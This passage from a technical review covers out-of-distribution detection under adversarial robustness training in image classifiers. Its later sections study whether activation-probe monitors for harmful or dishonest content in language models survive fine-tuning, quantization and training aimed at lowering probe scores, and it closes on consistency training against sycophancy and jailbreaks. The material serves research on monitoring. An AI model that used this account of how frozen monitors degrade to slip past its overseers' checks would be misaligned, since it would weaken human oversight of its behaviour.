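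The researchers call their explanation speculative. The penalty controls the gradient of one number, so it constrains sensitivity in only one direction at each point. In the two-number example, a network could satisfy the penalty by responding to x₁ while still ignoring x₂.

### Residual connections and spectral normalization

Liu and colleagues get both bounds from the design of the network. A residual block adds a correction g to its input instead of replacing it:

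h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)

Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch any change, by scaling down its weights when their largest singular value is too big. Suppose it keeps every correction g_l from stretching a change by more than a factor α, which is less than 1. The correction can then cancel at most a share α of any difference between two inputs, and the copied x carries the rest forward. Over m blocks whose input and output have the same size, the constants are

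L₁ = (1 − α)^m and L₂ = (1 + α)^m

With 16 blocks and α = 0.1, the features keep at least 19% of the distance between any two inputs and stretch it at most 4.6 times. With α = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.0015%, which is useless in practice, although a trained network may preserve much more. The lower bound depends on the copied x, because in a network without residual connections, the same limit on each layer would keep L₂ small but allow L₁ to be zero.

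Liu and colleagues don't aim for exact preservation. Most classifiers compress an image into a shorter list of features, which must lose some information. A very small α also pushes each block towards copying its input, so the block learns little.

Keeping distances in the features doesn't guarantee that the output will reflect them, since an ordinary final layer measures only how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. When Liu and colleagues tried spectral normalization with an ordinary final layer on the two moons dataset, the network stayed confident far from the data, so the signal survived in the features but didn't reach the output. An ordinary network with a Gaussian process as its final layer, which bases uncertainty on distance from training examples, also stayed confident near unfamiliar points because its features had collapsed. Only the combination of spectral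 normalization and a Gaussian process, which they call SNGP, became uncertain away from the data.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, left the final layer alone and read the features separately. After training a residual network with spectral normalization, they fitted a Gaussian to each class's features and flagged inputs with low density. These are AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs:

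| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax uncertainty | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Spectral normalization, feature density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

All three had about 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison with the ordinary network changes both the features and the detector, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing collapse. In a more specific test on handwritten digits, Mukhoti and colleagues fitted the same kind of density to a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, and to a residual network with spectral normalization. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in the VGG-16 but separated in the residual network.

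The results on ImageNet were weak. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, a collection chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. Feature density raised AUROC for a ResNet-50 from 51%, close to guessing, to 59%. For VGG-16, AUROC reached only 52%.

### Doubts about the explanation

If collapse causes missed detections, a stronger constraint against collapse should improve detection, at least until it starts to damage the classifier. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) varied the strength of several constraints on small image tasks and found no strong link between the strength of two-sided Lipschitz constraints and either detection or calibration. Postels, Segu and colleagues suspect that the distance measure is the problem. The constraints preserve ℓ2 distance between pixels, which Tramèr and colleagues showed matches human judgement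 poorly. A new symbol on a road sign may change fewer pixels than a shadow does, so a lower bound based on pixel distance preserves the shadow better than the symbol.

Postels and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty scores separated correct from incorrect answers under covariate shift. In a driving simulator with changing daylight and rain, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues had an AUROC of 47%, slightly worse than guessing, while ordinary softmax uncertainty had 85%. Density in feature space may indicate that rain is unusual, but not whether the model can still handle it. Such a score would be little help in a car that needs an alarm only when the model misreads a sign, even if the features kept all the information in the input.

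*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) found that two-sided constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or medical images of tissue. The constraints also made classifiers less accurate under covariate shift. For example, a digit classifier that has to keep information about colour does worse when the colours change. Krumpl and colleagues, like most others who tested robustness, used networks that already had residual connections, so the most effective known protection against collapse didn't prevent the losses at large ε.

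Directly controlling both constants still helps on small problems. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the two bounds into the network and reports higher accuracy on pictures of clothing and better detection of handwritten digits and letters as unfamiliar. This supports the mechanism, but the task is much easier than recognizing an unfamiliar class of photograph.

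Collapse of unfamiliar inputs also differs from neural collapse, in which the features of each familiar class shrink towards a single point late in training. Tight classes could help a detector by making unfamiliar images stand out more, or hurt it by removing the variation that marks those images as unusual. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that training with a loss that forces classes to be compact harms detection, but Li and colleagues gathered classes tightly and detected unfamiliar images well after adversarial training.

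*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on the layer and the task. In a small vision transformer, a late layer with stronger neural collapse had an average detection error of 83%, compared with 91% for an earlier layer with weaker collapse. Both errors are high. For classifying images from new datasets, the earlier layer's features were better, with an error of 53% compared with 64%. The earlier layer apparently contained more information about unfamiliar classes, even though the detector worked worse there.

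A detector can also fail when the features contain a usable signal. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet models and badly on others. They traced the difference to large variations in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the detector's assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Scaling every vector to length 1 improved detection consistently across 44 models, without retraining any of them. This could explain some of the differences Krumpl and colleagues found in how well each detector works on each model. However, the 44 models were chosen for their variety of architecture and pretraining, so the study doesn't show how much scaling would improve detection after adversarial training.

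### Frozen probes in language models

Language models allow cleaner tests because researchers can fit a detector to a model, update the model, and apply the same detector again. The usual detector is a linear probe, which projects the model's activations onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold. A frozen probe keeps its original direction and threshold when the model changes.

Suppose the activations of two groups of inputs spread equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ, and let Δ be the difference between the groups' averages. If the probe's direction makes an angle θ with Δ, then

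AUROC = Φ( ‖Δ‖ cos θ / (σ√2) )

With ‖Δ‖ = 3σ and θ = 0, the probe's AUROC is 0.98. If an update rotates Δ by 60 degrees away from the probe, cos θ falls to 0.5 and the AUROC drops to 0.86. If the update instead halves ‖Δ‖ without changing the direction of Δ, the frozen probe's AUROC also drops to 0.86. A new probe would reach 0.98 after the rotation but only 0.86 after the shrinkage.

The largest experiment of this kind is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to recognize harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read one of six layers at the last token of the prompt. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training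 sample.

Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The results below give AUC, which is another name for AUROC:

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
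| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The range for quantization covers three groups of methods. Merging the added weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how engineers serve the model.

How much fine-tuning degraded a probe depended on what the probe detected. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% of cases for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe lookalikes, even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals. AUC also understates the practical loss for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. The median AUC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate, the share of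 harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Most of the signal was still there. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The same prompts go through the old and the new model, and a regression finds the linear map A that best turns the new activations into the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped activations:

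score(x) = probe( A · h_new(x) )

In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 had degraded enough to need repair, and this method repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. Personal-information probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations.

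Other studies of language models also find that signals move, but the results are less uniform. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), earlier work shows that tools trained on a base model often keep working on its chat version, with some exceptions. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how training after pretraining changes what a model represents about a text's authorship. Probes that read the text itself changed little. At the final position, where the model prepares its answer, the information was reorganized. In four of six model families, even probes trained on the updated model decoded it less well there on at least one collection of texts. The information seems to have moved in some places and been partly lost in others.

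The length of training may also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes fast suppression of behaviour followed by slow drift of the underlying representations. A short round of fine-tuning could therefore suppress a signal in the output long before it damages the internal signal.

Some training erases information from a layer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained a language model to make its activations match a reconstruction of them from a probe's output, which removes any variation the reconstruction leaves out. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the information was gone from the activations they were trained on, although the model predicted text as well as before. In the same study, ordinary continued training made old probes useless within 1,500 steps. Rotating the activations back undid only about half of this drift,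 and undoing all of it required a more complicated linear map.

The evidence that the signal moves is only indirectly relevant to robustness training. Duan's updates taught the models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests and rewrite text without personal information, but none rewarded the models for treating perturbed and unperturbed inputs alike. An objective that directly penalized differences between the activations of two versions of an input might act more like the reconstruction objective than like Duan's fine-tuning.

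### When training targets the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a harsher kind of training, in which the monitored signal itself is the target. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen fitted probes to recognize harmful or dishonest text in a model's activations, then fine-tuned the model to bring its probe scores down. For a probe score z, where positive values mean harmful or dishonest, the training loss at each token was

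max(0, 1 + z)

so the loss reached zero only when the score was −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. In the main experiments, the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed.

One would expect this to destroy the signal if anything could, since the simplest way to satisfy the loss is to make harmful text look harmless to every probe. The researchers then discarded the probes and fitted new linear ones to the finished models. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

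| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against sixteen non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Frozen probes became unreliable under this kind of training, but a freshly trained probe could still detect the property, with a loss of at most three points. The training did change the models' behaviour. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.70 with the non-linear ones.

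This is strong evidence that pressure on a probe's reading doesn't necessarily erase the underlying information, but weaker evidence that a monitor would catch a real failure. The researchers trained the new probes on labelled examples and tested them on held-out examples of the same kind. These came from fixed collections of text, so the result doesn't guarantee that a probe would recognize harmful text that the trained model writes itself. The researchers could also name harmfulness in advance and collect examples of it, whereas the developers of the road-sign classifier have no examples of the forty-first sign.

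### Refitting the detector

Comparing a frozen detector with a new one can separate a moved signal from an erased one. Researchers would fit a detector to a model before robustness training and measure its AUROC, A_before. They would apply the same detector after training to get A_frozen, then fit a new detector of the same kind to the trained model to get A_refit. The share of the loss that refitting recovers is

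R = (A_refit − A_frozen) / (A_before − A_frozen)

Suppose the frozen detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 after robustness training. If the new detector scores 0.94, R is 0.95, and robustness training mostly moved the signal. If it scores 0.77, R is 0.1, and robustness training mostly removed the signal from that layer, at least for that kind of detector. Both detectors need the same amount of training data, because more data could raise A_refit even if no signal had moved.

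A low R at one layer isn't enough to show that the signal was erased, so the researchers would have to repeat the test at other layers and with other kinds of detector. The result also depends on how they fit the probe. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* fits probes to sequences that follow rules the model still uses, then tests them on rules that fine-tuning removed. High accuracy in that test requires the information about the removed rules to be intact and in the same form as the information about the current ones, so low accuracy could mean only that the form has changed.

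A high R can mislead too. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that probes could decode some information even from networks with random weights. Their accuracy on new text was 21% to 29% when the sentences had numbers, but 11% to 12% when the researchers removed the numbers. A probe may therefore succeed by using a pattern in its training examples that a deployed monitor can't rely on. It may also compute a signal that the model never computed, since a powerful enough detector could recognize an unfamiliar image from raw pixels. Fitting the same detector to a random network, and to the inputs alone, would show how much of its performance comes from the trained model.

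The new detector for unfamiliar inputs should be trained only on familiar data, or at least tested on kinds of unfamiliar input that were not used to train it. A probe trained to separate road signs from house numbers might do so perfectly and still fail to flag a new road sign.

The image experiments already include part of this test. Krumpl and colleagues re-tuned each detector for each network, so outdated tuning can't explain the large drop in average AUROC by ε = 5. But AUROC fell less for nearest-neighbour distance, which suggests that part of the signal was still in the features after it had weakened in the output. Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust features kept the main visible content of unfamiliar images also suggests this.

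Researchers could test how much of the signal remains by fitting several feature detectors at every layer of the networks trained at ε = 0 and ε = 5, using only familiar images, and comparing each network's best result on new classes. If robustness training only moves the signal, a detector at some layer of the ε = 5 network should perform nearly as well as the best detector on the ε = 0 network. If training suppresses the signal throughout the network, the gap between the networks should remain at every layer and grow with ε.

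## Can one model be both robust and alert?

The standard adversarial training objective has no term for unfamiliar inputs, which might be why this training makes models worse at detecting them. If so, developers could fix the problem by adding such a term, provided that robustness and detection are compatible.

### Two signs in fog

Suppose the car meets two signs in fog, a stop sign and one with a symbol outside the forty classes. Robustness requires the classifier to answer "stop" with high confidence on the first. Detection requires low confidence on the second, or some other reaction that a monitor can read. But in the fog both signs are greyish red shapes that look unlike the clear photographs in the training set. Training meant to change confidence on one sign may therefore change it on the other, either suppressing the alarm for the unknown sign or lowering confidence on the stop sign.

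Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that common ways of improving detection reduce robustness. Outlier exposure, for example, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over its classes when given images of things outside them. On CIFAR-10, this cut FPR95 from 42% to 7%, but accuracy on familiar images with added noise fell from 87% to 73%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 96%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the drop.

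The loss of accuracy depends on how heavily developers weight the outlier term and on the kind of corruption. In a separate comparison, a very small weight gave about nine tenths of the available improvement in FPR95 with less than half of the eventual loss of accuracy. Outlier exposure raised the error rate from 42% to 82% on images blurred as if through frosted glass, but only from 9.6% to 11.4% on images with fog, and it slightly reduced errors on low-contrast images.

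### When the conflict is unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on a classifier's loss on familiar objects under covariate shift:

loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √2 · E[ √(L_out − log K) ] − 2d

K is the number of classes, and L_out is the outlier-exposure loss, averaged over unfamiliar inputs. L_out reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier gives every class the same probability. As outlier training lowers L_out towards that minimum, the middle term shrinks and the lower limit on the loss rises.

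The last term, d, measures how differently networks of a given kind can treat the two groups of inputs. For any two such networks, we can calculate how much their predictions disagree on shifted familiar inputs minus how much they disagree on unfamiliar ones. The largest value over all pairs of networks is d. It is close to 0 if networks can't treat foggy stop signs differently from foggy unknown signs, and close to 1 if they can easily separate the two.

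For forty classes with unambiguous labels, the proof gives a C of at most 0.95. Even with perfect outlier training, the limit falls to zero once d reaches 0.475. Beyond that, it places no constraint on the loss, which can't be negative anyway. Zhang and colleagues argue that d should be small because unfamiliar inputs are so diverse that some will resemble familiar ones. This doesn't seem to follow, because d compares averages over whole distributions, and a few similar inputs would barely change it.

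The theorem also limits the loss, not the accuracy. If a classifier shown a stop sign gives "stop" a probability of 3% and every other sign slightly less, its loss is high but its answer is right. So the theorem doesn't show that the measured fall in accuracy had to happen.

The theorem does identify the case in which no training method can help. If the fog is thick enough to hide the symbols, no classifier can be confident about the stop sign and uncertain about the unknown one, so it should be uncertain about both. In thinner fog, the classifier can still use the symbols, so any conflict between robustness and alertness comes from how developers train the network.

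### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, takes the alarm away from the class probabilities. A DUL classifier outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If α₀ is the sum of the numbers, the average probability of class k is

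pₖ = αₖ / α₀

Suppose there are only three signs. The outputs (180, 10, 10) and (18, 1, 1) both give average probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, so the classifier gives the same answer with the same confidence. But the standard deviation of the top class's probability is about 2 percentage points for the first output and 6.5 for the second. A monitor can therefore distinguish the two cases by their spread but not by confidence alone.

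The spread is called distributional uncertainty, and DUL measures it as the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. Overall uncertainty is the entropy of the average probabilities. It combines distributional uncertainty with data uncertainty, which comes from classes that are hard to tell apart. On outliers, DUL raises distributional uncertainty and holds overall uncertainty steady, so data uncertainty has to fall. Zhang and colleagues observed this fall on pictures of textures.

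Training starts from a finished classifier and fine-tunes it on the loss

L(x, y) + λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the usual classification loss on familiar images, and the other two apply to example outliers. h₀ and p₀ are the distributional uncertainty and the class probabilities before fine-tuning. The second term penalizes the network until h has risen above h₀ by a margin m. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to penalize any change in the class probabilities. The weights λ and γ balance the terms. Outlier exposure lowers accuracy because reducing confidence on outliers also reduces it on noisy familiar images that resemble them, so DUL tries not to reduce confidence at all.

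These are the results on CIFAR-10, with shrunken ImageNet pictures as the example outliers:

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| POEM | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| SCONE | 96.0% | 78.8% | 7.0% |
| DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Energy fine-tuning widens the gap between the energy scores of familiar images and outliers, POEM selects the most informative outliers, and SCONE is designed to balance detection with accuracy under shift. DUL detects slightly less well than the best of these methods but loses no accuracy on noisy images.

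An additional experiment supports the explanation. Adding DUL's third term to energy fine-tuning raised accuracy on noisy images from 79.0% to 87.5%, while FPR95 rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure also restored accuracy, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Outlier exposure works by flattening the class probabilities, which the added term prevents.

DUL preserves a network's existing robustness but doesn't add to it. Across fifteen kinds of corruption, its average error on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for the untouched network. The experiments tested noise and natural corruptions, not deliberate attacks. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, every method's accuracy on noisy images was within about 1.5 points of the untouched network's, so there was little conflict between robustness and detection to resolve. DUL's FPR95 there was 49.1%, compared with 51.6% from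 simply using the untouched network's highest logit.

A bigger concern for the car is false alarms. A DUL classifier might read the foggy stop sign correctly and still flag it, because its distributional uncertainty also rises on familiar images as they get noisier. On CIFAR-10 images, the average h rose from −21.2 with no noise to −14.6 at the heaviest noise tested. The maximum possible h for ten classes is about −12.8. The FPR95 figures compare unfamiliar images with clean familiar ones, so they don't count false alarms on noisy familiar images.

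### Attacking the outliers too

A model that must withstand deliberate attacks needs adversarial training, and several groups have combined that with example outliers. An early version was RATIO, which Augustin, Meinke and Hein, in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, introduced in 2020. It minimizes

E_familiar[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₁ of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_outlier[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ of L(x + δ, uniform) ]

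The first half is standard adversarial training. The second half changes each outlier in the way that most raises the network's confidence, then trains the network to spread its probability evenly anyway. The network therefore learns to stay confident near familiar images and uncertain near outliers.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
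| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| RATIO, ε₁ = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

RATIO more than reversed the detection loss from adversarial training, while accuracy fell by half a point. Training on attacked outliers also made the network more robust on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 79.4% with adversarial training to 86.9% with RATIO, but outlier exposure without robustness training reached 91.9%, and RATIO's accuracy was seven points below an ordinary network's.

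Results under attack should be trusted less than results on unaltered images, because they depend on how hard the researchers tried to break their own method. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested earlier defences with attacks aimed at the detector's score. Some of the original tests had attacked only the classifier's answer, left familiar images unaltered, or used perturbations as small as 1/255. For a defence called OSAD, attacking the classification of familiar images left a detection AUROC of 81%, but attacking the detector directly reduced it to 54%.

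When both familiar and unfamiliar images were changed by up to 8/255, every earlier defence tested on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than guessing. This is a severe test because the attacker can move the two groups towards each other. Even a vision transformer with a Mahalanobis score, which had an AUROC of 99.5% without attacks, fell to 49.5% when only unfamiliar images were attacked and to 0% when both groups were.

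ATD keeps a robust feature extractor fixed and trains a separate network, the discriminator, to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones. The discriminator learns from attacked familiar images, attacked photographs of food, and artificial features from a generator. In the study that introduced ATD, the method scored 94.3% without attacks and 69.3% when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked. Softmax confidence from a network trained the same way as the extractor scored only 77.0% without attacks. This fits the view that robust features keep a signal that the output loses, although the discriminator also learned from example outliers.

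ATD, in turn, scored lower in the *HALO* study, which tested it on six sets of unfamiliar images, only three of them from the original tests, and trained its extractor without the additional data used originally. With both groups attacked, ATD averaged 48.9%, including 95.5% on handwritten digits. Without the digits, the average was 39.6%, or 51.8% with the additional data restored. So ATD's high original score was due partly to the extra data and probably also to the choice of test images.

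### HALO's joint loss

HALO (2025) replaces the two halves of RATIO's objective with separate terms for correct answers and stable answers. For a familiar image, the loss is

L(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) + γ · L(x + 2δ, ỹ)

and for an example outlier, it is

KL( f(x) ‖ uniform ) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The total loss is the familiar loss plus η times the outlier loss. In both losses, the first term trains the network to respond correctly to the unaltered image, and the β term trains it to keep that response stable under attack. By default, β is 3, η is 2 and γ is 0.5.

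The γ term, called the helper loss, discourages excessive invariance, the stability far beyond ε that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust digit classifiers. It doubles the perturbation, which takes the image beyond the trained limit, and trains the network to give the label ỹ that an ordinary network assigns to x + δ. But tiny changes can fool the ordinary network, so ỹ is a poor substitute for a person's judgement. At similar accuracy under attack, the helper loss modestly raised detection AUROC, from 90.2% to 92.0% without attacks and from 58.8% to 60.4% with both groups attacked.

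A two-dimensional example shows why HALO attacks both groups during training. Points from two familiar classes fill two squares near the centre of a plane, and outliers fill two squares in opposite corners. An attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 in each direction. The squares are far enough apart that the areas an attacker can reach never overlap, so a perfect classifier and detector exists. The researchers trained the same small network in four ways:

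| Attacks during training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Correct on unaltered points, but attacks succeed against both classification and detection |
| Familiar points only | Familiar points keep their class, but attacked outliers can pass as familiar |
| Outliers only | Outliers stay flagged, but attacks on familiar points still succeed |
| Both | Every point gets the right response under every permitted attack |

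One model can therefore, in principle, be robust and still detect unfamiliar inputs, as long as familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie more than twice the perturbation size apart. The example makes detection easier, though, because the training outliers come from the same regions as the test outliers.

For the test on real images, the researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 and drew outliers from an ImageNet-based collection. The results below are AUROCs averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that uses no outliers.

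| Training | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

HALO closed most of the gap between TRADES and outlier exposure in detection on unattacked inputs. HALO's improvement over TRADES is good evidence that much of the harm from plain adversarial training comes from what its loss leaves out.

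HALO classified 84.2% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Robustness training causes nearly all of this drop, because the same training without outliers reached 83.6%. HALO's accuracy under attack was 47.6%.

The choice of detector mattered here too. On HALO's network without attacks, energy scored 91.1%, maximum softmax probability 89.9%, and a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance 83.2%. Krumpl and colleagues found that distances in feature space held up best after adversarial training, but HALO's loss trains the network's output to respond to outliers, which may explain why scores computed from the output do better here.

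HALO has been tested more thoroughly than some of its predecessors. When both groups were attacked, increasing the attack from 40 steps to 120 lowered HALO's AUROC by less than 0.1 points, and attacks that didn't use HALO's own gradients were weaker. But HALO's designers ran these tests, and ATD had also passed its designers' checks.

### A guarantee for confidence

An attack can only show that a defence fails. A proof can rule out every attack of a given size, and Augustin and colleagues called a provable version of their method an open problem. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, solved part of it by combining a classifier with a separate discriminator that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar. The final probability of class k is

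pₖ(x) = q(x) · cₖ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

where cₖ(x) is the classifier's own probability. No cₖ can exceed 1, so the final confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. The researchers train the discriminator so that they can calculate an upper limit on q over every permitted change to an image. They do this by passing a range of possible pixel values through the network, layer by layer, instead of a single image.

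Suppose q provably stays below 0.2 for an unknown sign under every change of up to ε. With forty classes, the confidence then stays below 0.2 + 0.8/40, or 22%, whatever the classifier outputs.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that q will be low. If the discriminator gives a new sign a q of 0.95, the limit on confidence is just over 95%, which is useless. The discriminator also learns from example outliers, so a proof about one unfamiliar image doesn't extend to other kinds. Limiting confidence on unfamiliar signs also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the label the model gives a familiar sign or causing that sign to be flagged as unfamiliar.

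### Outliers the training did not include

All these methods use example outliers, and the car's developers can't photograph a sign they don't know about. Researchers normally keep the test classes out of the training outliers, but those classes can still have a lot in common with the outliers.

DUL's results show how much the choice matters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-100 classifiers with two different collections of outliers, both built from ImageNet or similar pictures. These are the shares of unfamiliar images that passed unflagged:

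| Unfamiliar images | Shrunken ImageNet as outliers | TIN-597 as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 44.7% | 7.1% |
| Scenes, shrunk (LSUN) | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Places | 21.1% | 65.4% |
| Textures | 3.1% | 34.5% |
| House numbers | 5.0% | 21.2% |

Neither collection was better for every kind of image, so a developer who tested only on cropped scenes would choose differently from one who tested on places. The two rows of scenes come from the same collection of photographs, but one uses small patches cut from them and the other uses whole pictures reduced in size. With shrunken ImageNet pictures as the training outliers, the detector caught every shrunken scene but missed 45% of the cropped ones. It had probably learned to recognize traces of shrinking as well as unfamiliar content.

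Robust training may make such gaps worse. In a two-dimensional illustration of ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking familiar points during training widened the region the detector accepts. Nearby outliers limited this expansion, but the region grew further in directions without outliers. This is the original worry about robustness training, that stability spreads wherever the training doesn't penalize it.

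Artificial outliers are one way to fill that space. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier generated about 10,000 of them with an image generator trained only on familiar data, then altered each one to look more familiar to the classifier. Training on the altered outliers improved detection on eight other image sets, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 94.4%. Generating outliers removes the need to collect them, but the generated images may not cover every direction either.

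But the method leaves familiar images unprotected. When Botschen and colleagues tried perturbing those too, performance fell significantly, so they dropped the idea. They also tested robustness with a single-step attack, which is much weaker than the attacks that broke earlier defences. So the method's high accuracy doesn't show that a model can be both alert and fully robust with little loss of performance.

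### Harder images and road signs

HALO worked less well on harder datasets than on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its average AUROC without attacks was about 78%, ten points below outlier exposure. With both groups attacked, its average was about 30%, and no method reached 50% on any set of unfamiliar images. HALO classified 61% of clean images correctly. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the researchers cut the perturbation size to 2/255, but HALO averaged only 66% without attacks. TRADES averaged 65%, so the example outliers, which had helped so much on CIFAR-10, added almost nothing.

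The number of classes doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers kept only 25 of CIFAR-100's classes, HALO's unattacked AUROC rose by just two points. But dropping the other classes also removed three quarters of the training images, which could have hidden some of the benefit of fewer classes. The cause is still unclear, and the results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are a strong reason not to assume that the CIFAR-10 solution works on other datasets.

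HALO did best on German traffic signs, with an AUROC of 99.8% without attacks and 94.3% with both groups attacked. But the unfamiliar images were pictures of textures, which are much easier to distinguish from road signs than an unfamiliar sign would be. HALO scored 83.4% without attacks and 48.9% with both groups attacked when distinguishing CIFAR-10's objects from CIFAR-100's, a task closer to spotting the forty-first sign. A better test for the car would leave several sign classes out of training, use no signs as example outliers, and then measure both accuracy on familiar signs and detection of the missing ones, in clear weather and in fog.

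## Language models trained to ignore parts of the prompt

A language model that answers "Saturn" when asked which planet has the most known moons may switch to "Jupiter" if the user adds, "I think it's Jupiter." Consistency training penalizes this switch, much as adversarial training penalizes an image classifier for changing its answer when a few pixels change. But added text is sometimes right or contains information the model lacks, and a model that learns to ignore added text in general will ignore it in these cases as well.

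### The model's own answer as the target

Consistency training pairs a clean prompt, which contains only the request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds text that shouldn't affect the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making a model treat both prompts alike.

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The original model first answers the clean prompt. Developers then fine-tune the model to give that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt, by minimizing

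−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

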